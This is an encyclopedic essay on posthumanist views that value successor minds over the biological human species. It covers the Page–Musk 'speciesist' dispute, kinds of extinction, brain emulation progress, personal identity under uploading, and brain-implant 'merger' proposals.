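# Posthumanist views that value humanity's successor minds over the survival of the biological species

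## What might survive of humanity: species, lineage, persons, values or minds

Some transhumanists and posthumanists hold that humanity's descendants, its living persons or its values are what is worth preserving, and that these could outlast the biological species *Homo sapiens*. They would continue through successors, which are minds that replace humans as the main bearers of intelligence or value. Successors might be digital copies of human brains, people who have gradually become part machine, or artificial minds not copied from any human. The idea grew out of twentieth-century writing on human improvement and robotics, and it now has supporters and opponents among philosophers and AI developers. Much of their disagreement arises because they mean different things by the survival of humanity.

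### The dispute between Larry Page and Elon Musk

The best-known argument on the subject took place at a party in Napa Valley, California, in July 2015. By several accounts, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and then its chief executive, called Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, a "speciesist" for preferring humans over machines. The psychologist Richard Ryder had coined "speciesism" in 1970 to mean prejudice against other animals.

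The physicist Max Tegmark was a guest that evening and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). By his account, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Tegmark calls Page's position digital utopianism and counts the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Richard Sutton among its defenders.

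*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report, describes the same quarrel. Its reporters interviewed two of the guests but do not name them, so Tegmark may be one of them and the two accounts may not be independent. In this account, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best one won. Musk answered that the machines would then destroy humanity. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023), puts the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013. That is probably a slip, or an earlier round of an argument the two men had many times.

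Musk told the story again under oath on April 28, 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he traced OpenAI's existence to Page's insult. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he had often told the story before. Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied it would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*).

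That reply goes well beyond anything in Tegmark, Isaacson or the Times report. Musk's oath gives it some weight, but he was a party to the case, and the story supported his claim that he had founded OpenAI as a charitable counterweight to Google. The jury rejected his suit in May, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the suit concerned OpenAI's conduct, so the verdict has no bearing on what Page said. All of these accounts report Page's words secondhand. The insult is well supported, but Musk is the only source for the claim that Page was ready to see humanity killed.

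The line about a natural and desirable next step now circulates as a statement of the position, but the wording is Tegmark's summary of Page's view. Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of these ideas, quotes it in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) as something that people in the technology sector contend.

The accounts also leave it unclear which view Page held. If humans merge with machines, humans take part in the future he wanted. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why consciousness would be less valuable in a machine, which suggests that he cared about conscious minds of any kind. But Tegmark recalls that over dinner the same evening, Page dismissed the question of whether machines would be conscious as a red herring. That is hard to reconcile with valuing machines because they are conscious.

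Page and Musk disagreed partly because they predicted different futures. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) first treats the gap between them as an unbridgeable difference in values, then describes futures that would put its author on either side. He could live with one in which artificial minds and cyborgs with recognisable hopes, art and politics settle the galaxy and remember their human forebears fondly, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or peacefully dwindle. He would resist one in which a machine without consciousness kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips. He still objects to successors taking humanity's place by force, however admirable they might be.

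### Transhumanism, the posthuman and critical posthumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of human nature. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay. He thought that humanity could deliberately transcend itself as a whole species, not just in a few gifted individuals, and he expected people to remain human as they did so. In 1998 an international group of transhumanists drafted the Transhumanist Declaration, which they have since revised. It envisaged overcoming ageing, the limits of human thinking, involuntary suffering and confinement to the Earth. It also supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including any artificial minds that people might create. Neither Huxley nor the Declaration called for replacing the human species.

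The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further than Huxley. In a passage that Torres (2023) quotes in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, he calls human nature a work in progress and hopes that people will eventually become posthuman, "beings with vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". The term covers any such being that is descended from humans or made by them, whether it has a biological body and was born to parents or is a computer program.

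Tegmark divides life into stages according to how much of itself it can design. Bacteria inherit both their bodies and their behaviour from evolution. Humans, in the second stage, inherit their bodies but design much of their "software" (languages, skills and knowledge) through learning. Life in the third stage would redesign its physical form as well. Huxley's improved humans would belong mostly to the second stage, while Bostrom's posthumans could belong to the third. Whether posthumans in the third stage would still be human is an open question.

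Critical posthumanists, a separate school in the humanities, use the word "posthuman" for nearly the opposite purpose. They question the privileged idea of "the human" inherited from European thought. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles attacked the belief that a mind is a pattern of information that could leave its body, and she wanted an account of human beings that takes their bodies and mortality seriously. In *The Posthuman* (2013), the philosopher Rosi Braidotti argued that humanists had presented one sort of person, typically male, white and European, as the standard for everyone, and had set that figure above other living things. Both writers use the posthuman as a way of understanding people now, and neither proposes successors. Page's complaint about speciesism resembles Braidotti's complaint about human privilege, but she wants humans to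 take a humbler place among animals and ecosystems, while he wanted freedom for digital minds.

Those who do expect successors describe three routes to them. The first is uploading, in which engineers would copy the structure and activity of a particular brain and run the resulting mind on a computer. The second is merger, in which living people would join themselves to machine intelligence step by step, until most of their thinking was artificial. The third is AI built from scratch, which would be neither a copy nor an extension of any particular human. A person can welcome one route and dread another. Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone, but he also described his brain-chip company Neuralink as a safety measure that would work through "AI-human symbiosis", according to Roytburg.

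### Three kinds of extinction

If humanity can have successors, "human extinction" can mean more than one thing. Torres distinguishes several kinds, three of which bear on the dispute. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* ceases to exist forever, whether or not it leaves successors. Final extinction happens when it ceases to exist forever and leaves none. Normative extinction happens when humanity leaves successors that lack an attribute they ought to have, such as consciousness.

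One example separates them. Suppose that the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies in some future year, and consider what might remain.

| What remains | Terminal extinction | Final extinction | Normative extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successors of any kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conscious, genetically engineered posthumans with every attribute that successors ought to have | Yes | No | No |
| Intelligent machines without consciousness | Yes | No | Yes, if successors ought to be conscious |

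The last entry is conditional because the third kind of extinction, normative extinction, depends on the standard a successor must meet. Two people could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether it had occurred, because one requires a successor to be conscious and the other requires only intelligence. Terminal extinction needs no such standard, apart from a biologist's judgement about where the species ends.

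Torres uses "successor" for anything that comes after humanity. An AI that murdered everyone on Earth would therefore count as one, and humanity would have avoided final extinction only because the AI survived. These definitions classify outcomes regardless of how they came about. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) therefore also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. Someone who objects to a violent takeover is objecting to the process, while someone who would regret a world without humans even after a painless and voluntary ending is objecting to the condition.

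Torres also claims that transhumanists and members of several allied movements worry about final and normative extinction but are ultimately indifferent to terminal extinction. The evidence for this is uneven. Torres quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who warns that preserving humanity forever as it is now could squander its potential, and Bostrom, who writes that permanently preventing any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe (roughly, a permanent loss of humanity's potential). Both say that something would be lost if nobody ever became posthuman. It does not follow that they would be content for the remaining humans to disappear, and Torres grants that posthumans and unaltered humans might live side by side. The claim fits Moravec far better, because he cheerfully expected machines to replace the human race.

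### Five things that "humanity survives" could require

Philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways without clear agreement, as Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’*. Torres distinguishes a narrow sense, which means *Homo sapiens*, from a broad sense that also includes any successors we might have, even wholly non-biological ones. Some who use the broad sense add that the successors must have a moral status comparable to ours. A person who says "I oppose human extinction" in the broad sense might look forward to the end of *Homo sapiens*, yet might seem to agree with a listener who wants the species to survive.

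Two senses are still too few, because people who accept the broad one want different things from a successor. These differences matter to anyone who applies a survival standard, under which a future counts as a success only if humanity survives in it. Such a standard could require any of at least five things.

Humanity's survival could mean that *Homo sapiens* continues to exist as a biological population. This is the everyday meaning, and it places few conditions on how people live. A few thousand humans kept in a pen by machines, as Torres imagines, would count as survival for as long as they bred.

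Humanity's survival could require an unbroken line of descent, in which each generation comes from the one before. Genetically engineered posthumans would pass this test even if biologists classed them as a new species. The past offers some support for this reading, since *Homo sapiens* itself descends from earlier species that no longer exist, and few people regard that as a disaster for those ancestors. The test is harder to apply to an AI built from scratch. Anyone who calls such an AI humanity's offspring has to explain why building a machine should count as descent in the way that having a child does.

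Humanity's survival could instead mean that the people now alive continue to live. Unless medicine greatly extends human life, everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years, but nobody calls that the extinction of humanity as long as there are grandchildren. This is therefore an odd way to define humanity's survival, though the desire for personal survival is a powerful motive. Torres suggests that some people want the change to digital life to come soon because uploading might let them live forever, and mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was one of 25 people who had signed up by 2018 to have a company preserve their brains.

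Human values are a fourth candidate. On this view, the future must continue to reflect things that people care about, such as friendship, knowledge, beauty or fairness. A machine with no human ancestor could meet this condition, and a biological human population could fail to meet it if, over many generations, its members came to care about none of these things. Proponents also need to explain whose values count and how much those values can change before they are no longer the same.

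The weakest demand is that there be some minds that are moral patients, meaning that their welfare or interests matter for their own sake. These minds need no tie to humanity. A happy civilisation in another galaxy would meet the demand even if every human died tomorrow and left nothing behind. A person who asks for no more than this is arguably no longer talking about humanity's survival, but about what made that survival worth wanting.

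To see how far the five diverge, suppose that over several decades every living person freely chooses to upload. The scan destroys the brain, so each biological body dies as the copy begins to run. Nobody has biological children any more. The uploads remember their earlier lives, keep up their friendships and projects, and in time create new digital minds.

| What must survive | Does it survive? | What the answer depends on |
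|---|---|---|
| The species | No | Nothing further; this is terminal extinction |
| An unbroken line of descent | Disputed | Whether copying a brain, or designing a digital child, counts as descent |
| The persons now alive | Disputed | Whether an upload is the same person as the human whose brain was scanned |
| Human values | Yes, at first | Whether the uploads later edit themselves or drift |
| Some minds that matter | Yes, if uploads are moral patients | Whether a mind on a computer can be conscious, or can matter without being conscious |

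The survival of persons depends on whether uploads are the same persons as the people they were made from. If they are, more of the people now alive survive in this future than in any ordinary one, because everyone eventually dies in the ordinary ones. If they are not, everyone has died, and the replicas left behind wrongly believe that they survived.

Whether this future would be bad depends partly on whether Being Extinct matters in its own right. Torres holds what they call an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad, through suffering or early death. If everyone freely decided not to have children, Torres writes, the disappearance of the species would not be bad. So Torres, one of the sharpest critics of successor-minded futurists, need not object to the end of *Homo sapiens* as such. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom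 Torres cites for the opposing view, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime because of the happiness that would never exist. Sidgwick did not consider uploads, but if they can be happy and there are enough of them, his reasoning gives no grounds for objecting to this future.

Both verdicts depend on facts about the uploads. Sidgwick's argument holds only if they have experiences, and Torres's view depends on whether the scan killed anyone. If an upload is a different person from the human who was scanned, then the process cut short every human life on Earth, and people consented to it only because they expected to wake up.

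## Uploading, and whether a copied mind is the same person

Whether uploading kills the person depends on what the scan does to the brain and on what makes someone the same person over time. Neuroscientists have made progress on copying the brain. Philosophers disagree about personal identity, and the same procedure counts as survival under some of their main theories and as death under others.

### How engineers would copy a brain

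Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up the plan that researchers still broadly follow. In practice it takes five steps.

Technicians first pump chemicals through the brain to fix its cells in place before they decay. They then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which destroys the brain. Next, software traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has fused two cells into one or cut a fibre short. The result is a wiring map, or connectome, showing which neurons (nerve cells) touch which others and how often.

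To make a wiring map run, modellers must also set each cell's parameters, such as how much input it needs before it fires and how strongly each synapse (a contact between two neurons) passes on a signal. Finally, they run the model and connect it to a real or simulated body so that it can sense and act.

Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. If x(t) is the state of a brain at time t and I is the input it receives, then its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model that produces the same outputs from the same inputs is a simulation, and it is an emulation only if its rule for changing state also matches f.

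*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a language model trained on someone's diary to illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would contain the memory or could report that it was missing.

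Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers would not need to understand how a brain produces thought to copy it, just as a scribe can copy a manuscript without understanding its language. But their plan assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail between single atoms and the whole brain, a modeller can summarise everything smaller without changing how the larger parts behave. Computers have this property because their logic operations do not depend on the path of each electron. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains do too, emulation is infeasible.

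Some people hope to complete the first step now and leave the others to later generations. In 2018, Sam Altman joined a waiting list run by Nectome, an American start-up, and paid a refundable $10,000 deposit, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. Nectome's method combines chemical fixation with cold storage. The Argentine newspaper Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* describes a 2015 paper in which researchers used this method to preserve fine neural structure in rabbit and pig brains.

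In 2018 the preservation chemicals had to enter a living brain, and the method's developers called the procedure "100 percent fatal". In a later pig experiment, described in the Emirati newspaper البيان's *تجربة ناجحة لحفظ الدماغ من التلف بعد الوفاة* (2026), Nectome's team began ten minutes after death and cooled the brain to −32 °C. A brain preserved this way never works again, but the company is storing its structure in case somebody later learns to read it.

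### Worms, flies and a cubic millimetre of human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom thought human brain emulation was possible before mid-century if it required no more detail than the electrical activity within each neuron. They expected computing power and money for scanning to be the most likely obstacles. By their estimate, a million dollars would buy enough supercomputing for a human brain by 2019 if simple firing neurons sufficed, but only by 2111 if modellers had to track individual molecules.

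Research teams have already run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the field is now short of data about what real neurons do, and that computer memory and the links between chips limit the largest models more than processing speed does.

Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026). HHMI Janelia then worked with Google and other partners to map a male fly's brain and nerve cord (*Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system*, 2025). That map was published in September 2026, and Januszewski and Jain call it the largest of any brain to date in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). It covers more than 166,000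 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The mouse and human figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | What the map covers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | The whole nervous system | 302 |
| Female fruit fly | The whole brain | 139,255 |
| Male fruit fly | The brain and nerve cord | More than 166,000 |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 120,000 |
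| Human | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | About 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104 |

A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as in the male fly map. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at that rate, a human map would cost $10 trillion.

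Estimates of what it would take to map the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a full mouse map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and take up to 17 years. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a researcher who spent a year studying the field, now gives about five years and $100 million. That estimate relies on three new methods: swelling the tissue so that ordinary light can image it, marking each neuron with its own colour, and proofreading with AI. Its author expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, but acknowledges that scaling these methods up to humans may be hard.

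A wiring map does not show how each cell behaves, so modellers still have to guess. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, led the work on the best-known model of the fly brain. Each neuron in it gathers current, leaks some away, fires when it reaches a threshold and resets. As Троицкий вариант — Наука explains, the team measured only the wiring and the number of contacts. They used another model's predictions for which chemical each synapse releases, and gave every neuron the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

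Even so, biologists could test the model's predictions. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it does when a real fly tastes something sweet. The team then used light to activate the neurons in living flies that the model had identified. The results matched some of the predictions but not others.

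In March 2026, a start-up called Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. In its video, a virtual fly walks, grooms itself and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model was Shiu's published one, with over 125,000 neurons, and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. Eon also said it would emulate a mouse within two years, which is less time than the optimistic estimate in the Asimov Press essay allows just for mapping the brain.

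A lifelike video is weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three co-authors (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, although worms have no legs and the combination made no biological sense. Eon may have used a sounder method, but outsiders cannot tell from its video.

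Several kinds of data are missing even for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found no species in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually and simultaneously. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to detect single impulses. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Most importantly, nobody can yet reliably tell what a neuron does from what it looks like. This matters most for humans, because a preserved brain reveals only its structure.

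### Would an emulation be conscious?

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the possible results of emulation. Fifth on their scale was an emulation that behaved like a particular individual and kept most of that individual's memories and skills. They ranked conscious emulations and emulations that truly continued the original person higher, but declined to assess either because both are poorly understood and hard to test.

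Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. On consciousness he leans towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. He argues mainly from a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip receives and sends exactly the signals that its neuron did, so the patient's behaviour never changes, and she still says that she is conscious.

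If a person's neurons were replaced one by one during uploading, her consciousness could vanish at a single replacement, fade over many, or stay. If it vanished all at once, one neuron, or even part of one, would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, at some stage she might see only in black and white, yet sincerely describe vivid colours and notice nothing wrong. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe. He concludes that consciousness would stay throughout, and that a complete upload would therefore be conscious.

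Others hold that consciousness needs a living brain. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that mental states depend on the particular chemistry of brains, so simulating a brain on a computer would not by itself produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anything wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Being You* (2021), ties experience to a body's continual work of keeping itself alive, which software does not have to do.

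A biological theorist can also accept Chalmers's second possibility. The patient's chips produce her reports and would produce the same ones whether or not her experience had faded, so her insistence that nothing has changed is no evidence either way. It would be strange for her to be wrong about her own experience, but the surgery that caused the mistake would also be strange.

Chalmers accepts that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but argues that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties therefore carry over into a simulation, and he thinks consciousness is one of them. He adds that nobody understands how neurons produce consciousness any better than how silicon could. That is a good reason not to rule out conscious uploads, although the two cases are not quite equal, because we know that some brains are conscious but have no confirmed case in silicon.

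His argument also applies only to exact functional duplicates. The fly model, which gives every neuron the same threshold, is far from exact. A functionalist therefore has as much reason as anyone to distrust an upload that merely talks like the original, since a program trained on a diary might do the same. Chalmers predicts that people will stop doubting once their own friends and relatives behave normally after partial replacements. He may well be right, but they would stop doubting just as readily if the replacements had dimmed their relatives' experience without changing their behavior.

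### Theories of what makes a person survive

Even if uploads are conscious, an upload could be a different person from the original, just as identical twins are different people however alike they are. Philosophers disagree about what would make an upload the same person.

On bodily theories, a person lasts only as long as a particular living brain or organism does. Destructive scanning therefore kills the person, and the upload is someone new with copies of that person's memories. On psychological theories, a person lasts as long as their memories, intentions and character carry forward, with each stage causing the next in the right way. An accurate upload would meet that condition.

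Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that both camps attach too much importance to identity. He considered a person whose brain hemispheres are successfully transplanted into different bodies. The original person cannot be identical to both of the people who wake up, because those two are not identical to each other. But if only one hemisphere had survived, most of us would say that the person had survived, and the survival of the other hemisphere as well should not mean that the person died. Parfit concluded that we have reason to care about the psychological connection itself, which he called relation R, rather than identity, and that this relation can hold between one person now and two people later.

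Philosophers disagree on the answer. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 17% favoured a biological view, and 12% thought identity was a further fact beyond any facts about bodies or psychology. The survey asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate out of new matter, though not about uploading. Overall, 38% leaned towards saying the person survives and 31% towards saying the person dies. The split was 67% to 22% among those with a psychological view, and 12% to 70% among those with a biological view.

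### Two uploads from one scan

A scan is a file, and a computer can run the same file twice. Suppose engineers destructively scan a man called Dave and start two uploads, A and B. Each has the same claim to be Dave, so if A is Dave then B is too, and A and B are the same person. But A can learn French while B is switched off, so they are two people, and neither is Dave. It also seems wrong that A's identity should depend on whether somebody started B. So if A is not Dave when B is running, A is not Dave when it runs alone.

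Chalmers describes a version of uploading in which the scan leaves the brain intact. DigiDave wakes up in a computer, while BioDave keeps Dave's body and, most people would say, Dave's house and marriage. If DigiDave is only a copy in this case, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave would turn that copy into Dave.

One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely. On this view, DigiDave is a copy as long as BioDave lives, and is Dave otherwise. This blocks the argument, but it makes Dave's survival depend on events that need not physically affect him. If there are two equally good uploads, neither is the closest, so an engineer in another building could end Dave's life by starting the second one.

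Parfit's approach handles this case better. Dave is identical to neither upload, but each preserves what matters in survival, so he need not dread the scan. Chalmers thinks this is the best answer available to an optimist about uploading. It leaves a practical problem, since both uploads can claim Dave's house and marriage. Bodily theorists need no answer to the duplication case because they already hold that neither upload is Dave.

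### Replacing one per cent a month

Chalmers defends conscious uploads with an imagined surgery, which is also the basis of his main argument that they would be the same people as the originals. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with an equivalent circuit each month for 100 months. Dave is surely still Dave after one month, and it is hard to see how any later 1% could make him someone else. If every monthly step preserves him, then he is still the same person after 100 months, when none of his biological brain is left.

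Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over years, he should survive it over hours, and then over minutes or seconds. The limit of that series is instant replacement, which amounts to a destructive scan followed by switching on the upload. Starting from the premise that replacing 1% is harmless, the argument therefore implies that Dave survives the scan, which contradicts the duplication argument.

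A critic can object that small steps add up, as when someone loses one hair at a time and ends up bald. Survival may also come in degrees, so that Dave dies slowly over the 100 months. Chalmers answers that the matter in every brain is replaced over the years, and nobody thinks this is killing us. A bodily theorist can reply that this ordinary turnover leaves a living organism in place, while replacing the brain with chips does not.

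The pessimist can also reject the step from gradual to instant uploading. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace its planks one by one, but a replica built from scratch is a different ship. On this view, gradual uploading preserves Dave's identity through a series of partly replaced brains, which instant copying skips. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. He is fairly confident that a person survives gradual uploading, but unsure enough about destructive uploading that he would hesitate to undergo it.

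He sounded less worried in remarks that the science writer Carl Zimmer quotes in *Brain Cuttings* (2011). He recommends uploading one neuron at a time while staying conscious. For people who die before that is possible, he offers what he calls the Buddhist view, that waking each morning is already a little like the start of a new person. On that view, an upload built after their death would be good enough.

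The reply about intermediate stages would let someone accept gradual uploading and refuse the scan, but laboratories are developing only the destructive scan. Fixing and slicing a dead brain is an established technique, while nobody has a device that can learn a living neuron's behaviour and take its place. Gradual replacement would also only briefly delay the duplication problem, because somebody could copy Dave's mind the day after it became software.

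The puzzle also affects people who do not want a digital afterlife. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism*, a 2024 article in *Philosophy*, argues that the later and more radical stages of human enhancement would require either uploading or gradually replacing the nervous system.

### A thousand people, scanned and run

Suppose that 1,000 people volunteer for destructive scanning, that the technique works perfectly, and that the uploads are conscious. The first column of figures below shows how many volunteers survive. The second shows how many survive if engineers run two uploads from every scan, and the third shows how many survive if each scan instead produces one upload and leaves the original person unharmed.

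| Theory | Original destroyed, one upload | Original destroyed, two uploads | Original unharmed, one upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Psychological continuity, if it forbids branching | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Closest continuer | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Parfit's relation R | 1,000 have what matters | 1,000 have what matters | 1,000 have what matters |

The theory in the second row, which forbids branching, absurdly implies that a painless scan kills people who then get up and go home, merely because a computer is running their copies. Its defenders can repair it by favouring the closest continuer, but running a second upload is then still fatal. Only the theories in the first and last rows avoid making a volunteer's life depend on what happens to a copy, and they give opposite verdicts on the plan the volunteers signed up for. Someone who thinks identity is a further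 fact could not fill in a row, since no inspection of the brains or the uploads would settle the count.

A cautious volunteer might put figures on these doubts. Suppose there is an 80% chance that uploads are conscious, and a 60% chance that a conscious upload carries on the original person in whatever sense matters. The expected number of survivors among 1,000 volunteers is then 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 480. The actual number would be either 1,000 or zero, because the same theory is true for every volunteer. When people take a risky drug, some of them live and can warn the rest, but the uploads would all report success whether or not the volunteers had survived.

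The survival of the species does not depend on any of these theories. *Homo sapiens* continues after the volunteers are scanned unless they are the last humans alive, in which case scanning them is terminal extinction. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, an essay hostile to Altman's hopes of merging with AI, argues that uploads would differ so much from biological humans that we would class them as a new species of "digital posthumans". Biologists would probably agree, since uploads would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories directly.

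Values are the easiest thing for uploading to preserve, at least at first. An emulation faithful enough to keep a volunteer's memories and character would still love the same children and hold the same political opinions, whichever theory of identity is true. If the bodily theory is true, 1,000 people have died and left behind 1,000 others who care about everything they cared about. If uploads are not conscious, they still act on the same preferences but do not feel them.

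That result depends on the copy being as accurate as the example supposes. Dopamine and other neuromodulators affect what a person wants and how much, but current brain models mostly leave them out. An upload that reproduced the brain's wiring but not its chemistry might remember its children perfectly and no longer care about them.

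## Merging with machines by gradual enhancement

Unlike uploading, merger would let people keep their brains while they gradually added machine intelligence. Its best-known supporters, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, present it as a way for humans to keep their place among more intelligent machines.

### The case for joining the machines

Kurzweil popularised the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. He did not regard the merger as the end of humanity, because he saw humans as the species that always tries to go beyond its limits.

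Kurzweil still holds this view. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up whose planned brain interface would use inhaled nanoparticles (Oreskovic 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He told the company's guests that the point of humans is to "go to greater frontiers, expand who we are" (IBTimes Australia, *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*). By that standard, humanity's survival is very easy to achieve, because an AI built from scratch would count as human if it were restless enough, though a person content with an ordinary life hardly would.

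In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argued that humans and AI should become one team, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and said that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Without a merge, he wrote, humanity might serve as a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. But a merge would remove the conflict only if everyone joined, because any AI that stayed separate would still be a rival, and people who refused might be too.

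Altman has since sounded calmer. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported, and in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them, as quoted in The Nation. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* doubts that these goals differ much, and argues that even his good outcome would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. That is true of some versions of his merge but not of others. His earlier post on the merge counts both putting electrodes in the brain and becoming close friends with a chatbot as merging, and the friendship would not end the species.

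In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, an August 2024 interview, Musk says that Neuralink's long-term aim is to improve the symbiosis of humans and AI by letting them exchange information faster. An AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second and a person at a few bits, so for the AI even a friendly conversation would be "like talking to a tree". He forecasts that implants might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in about five years.

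### Brain implants in 2026

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, that a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine electrode threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Before the implant, Arbaugh used a computer with a stick in his mouth. He can now make chess moves on his laptop by thinking.

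Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. By late November it had more than 30, according to *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026). That month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a larger trial in people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses them. The FDA has not approved the implant itself, which remains experimental (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Across all companies, about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

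Neuralink has progressed more slowly than Musk forecast. He hoped for ten patients by the end of 2024, but the company had implanted three. In a post on December 31, 2025, which appears in Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, he promised "high-volume production" in 2026.

Each implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 100 million neurons in the brain, and not all of them work. In the second patient, only about 400 gave signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says signals have improved in most later patients. In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, reached by training its decoding software on 50,000 hours of brain recordings. The figure below for a computer mouse is also Neuralink's and comes from Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

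| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| A person's communication, averaged over a whole day (Musk's estimate) | Less than 1 |
| An able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink's record, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| Musk's forecast for about 2029 | 1,000,000 |
| An AI (Musk's example) | 1,000,000,000,000 or more |

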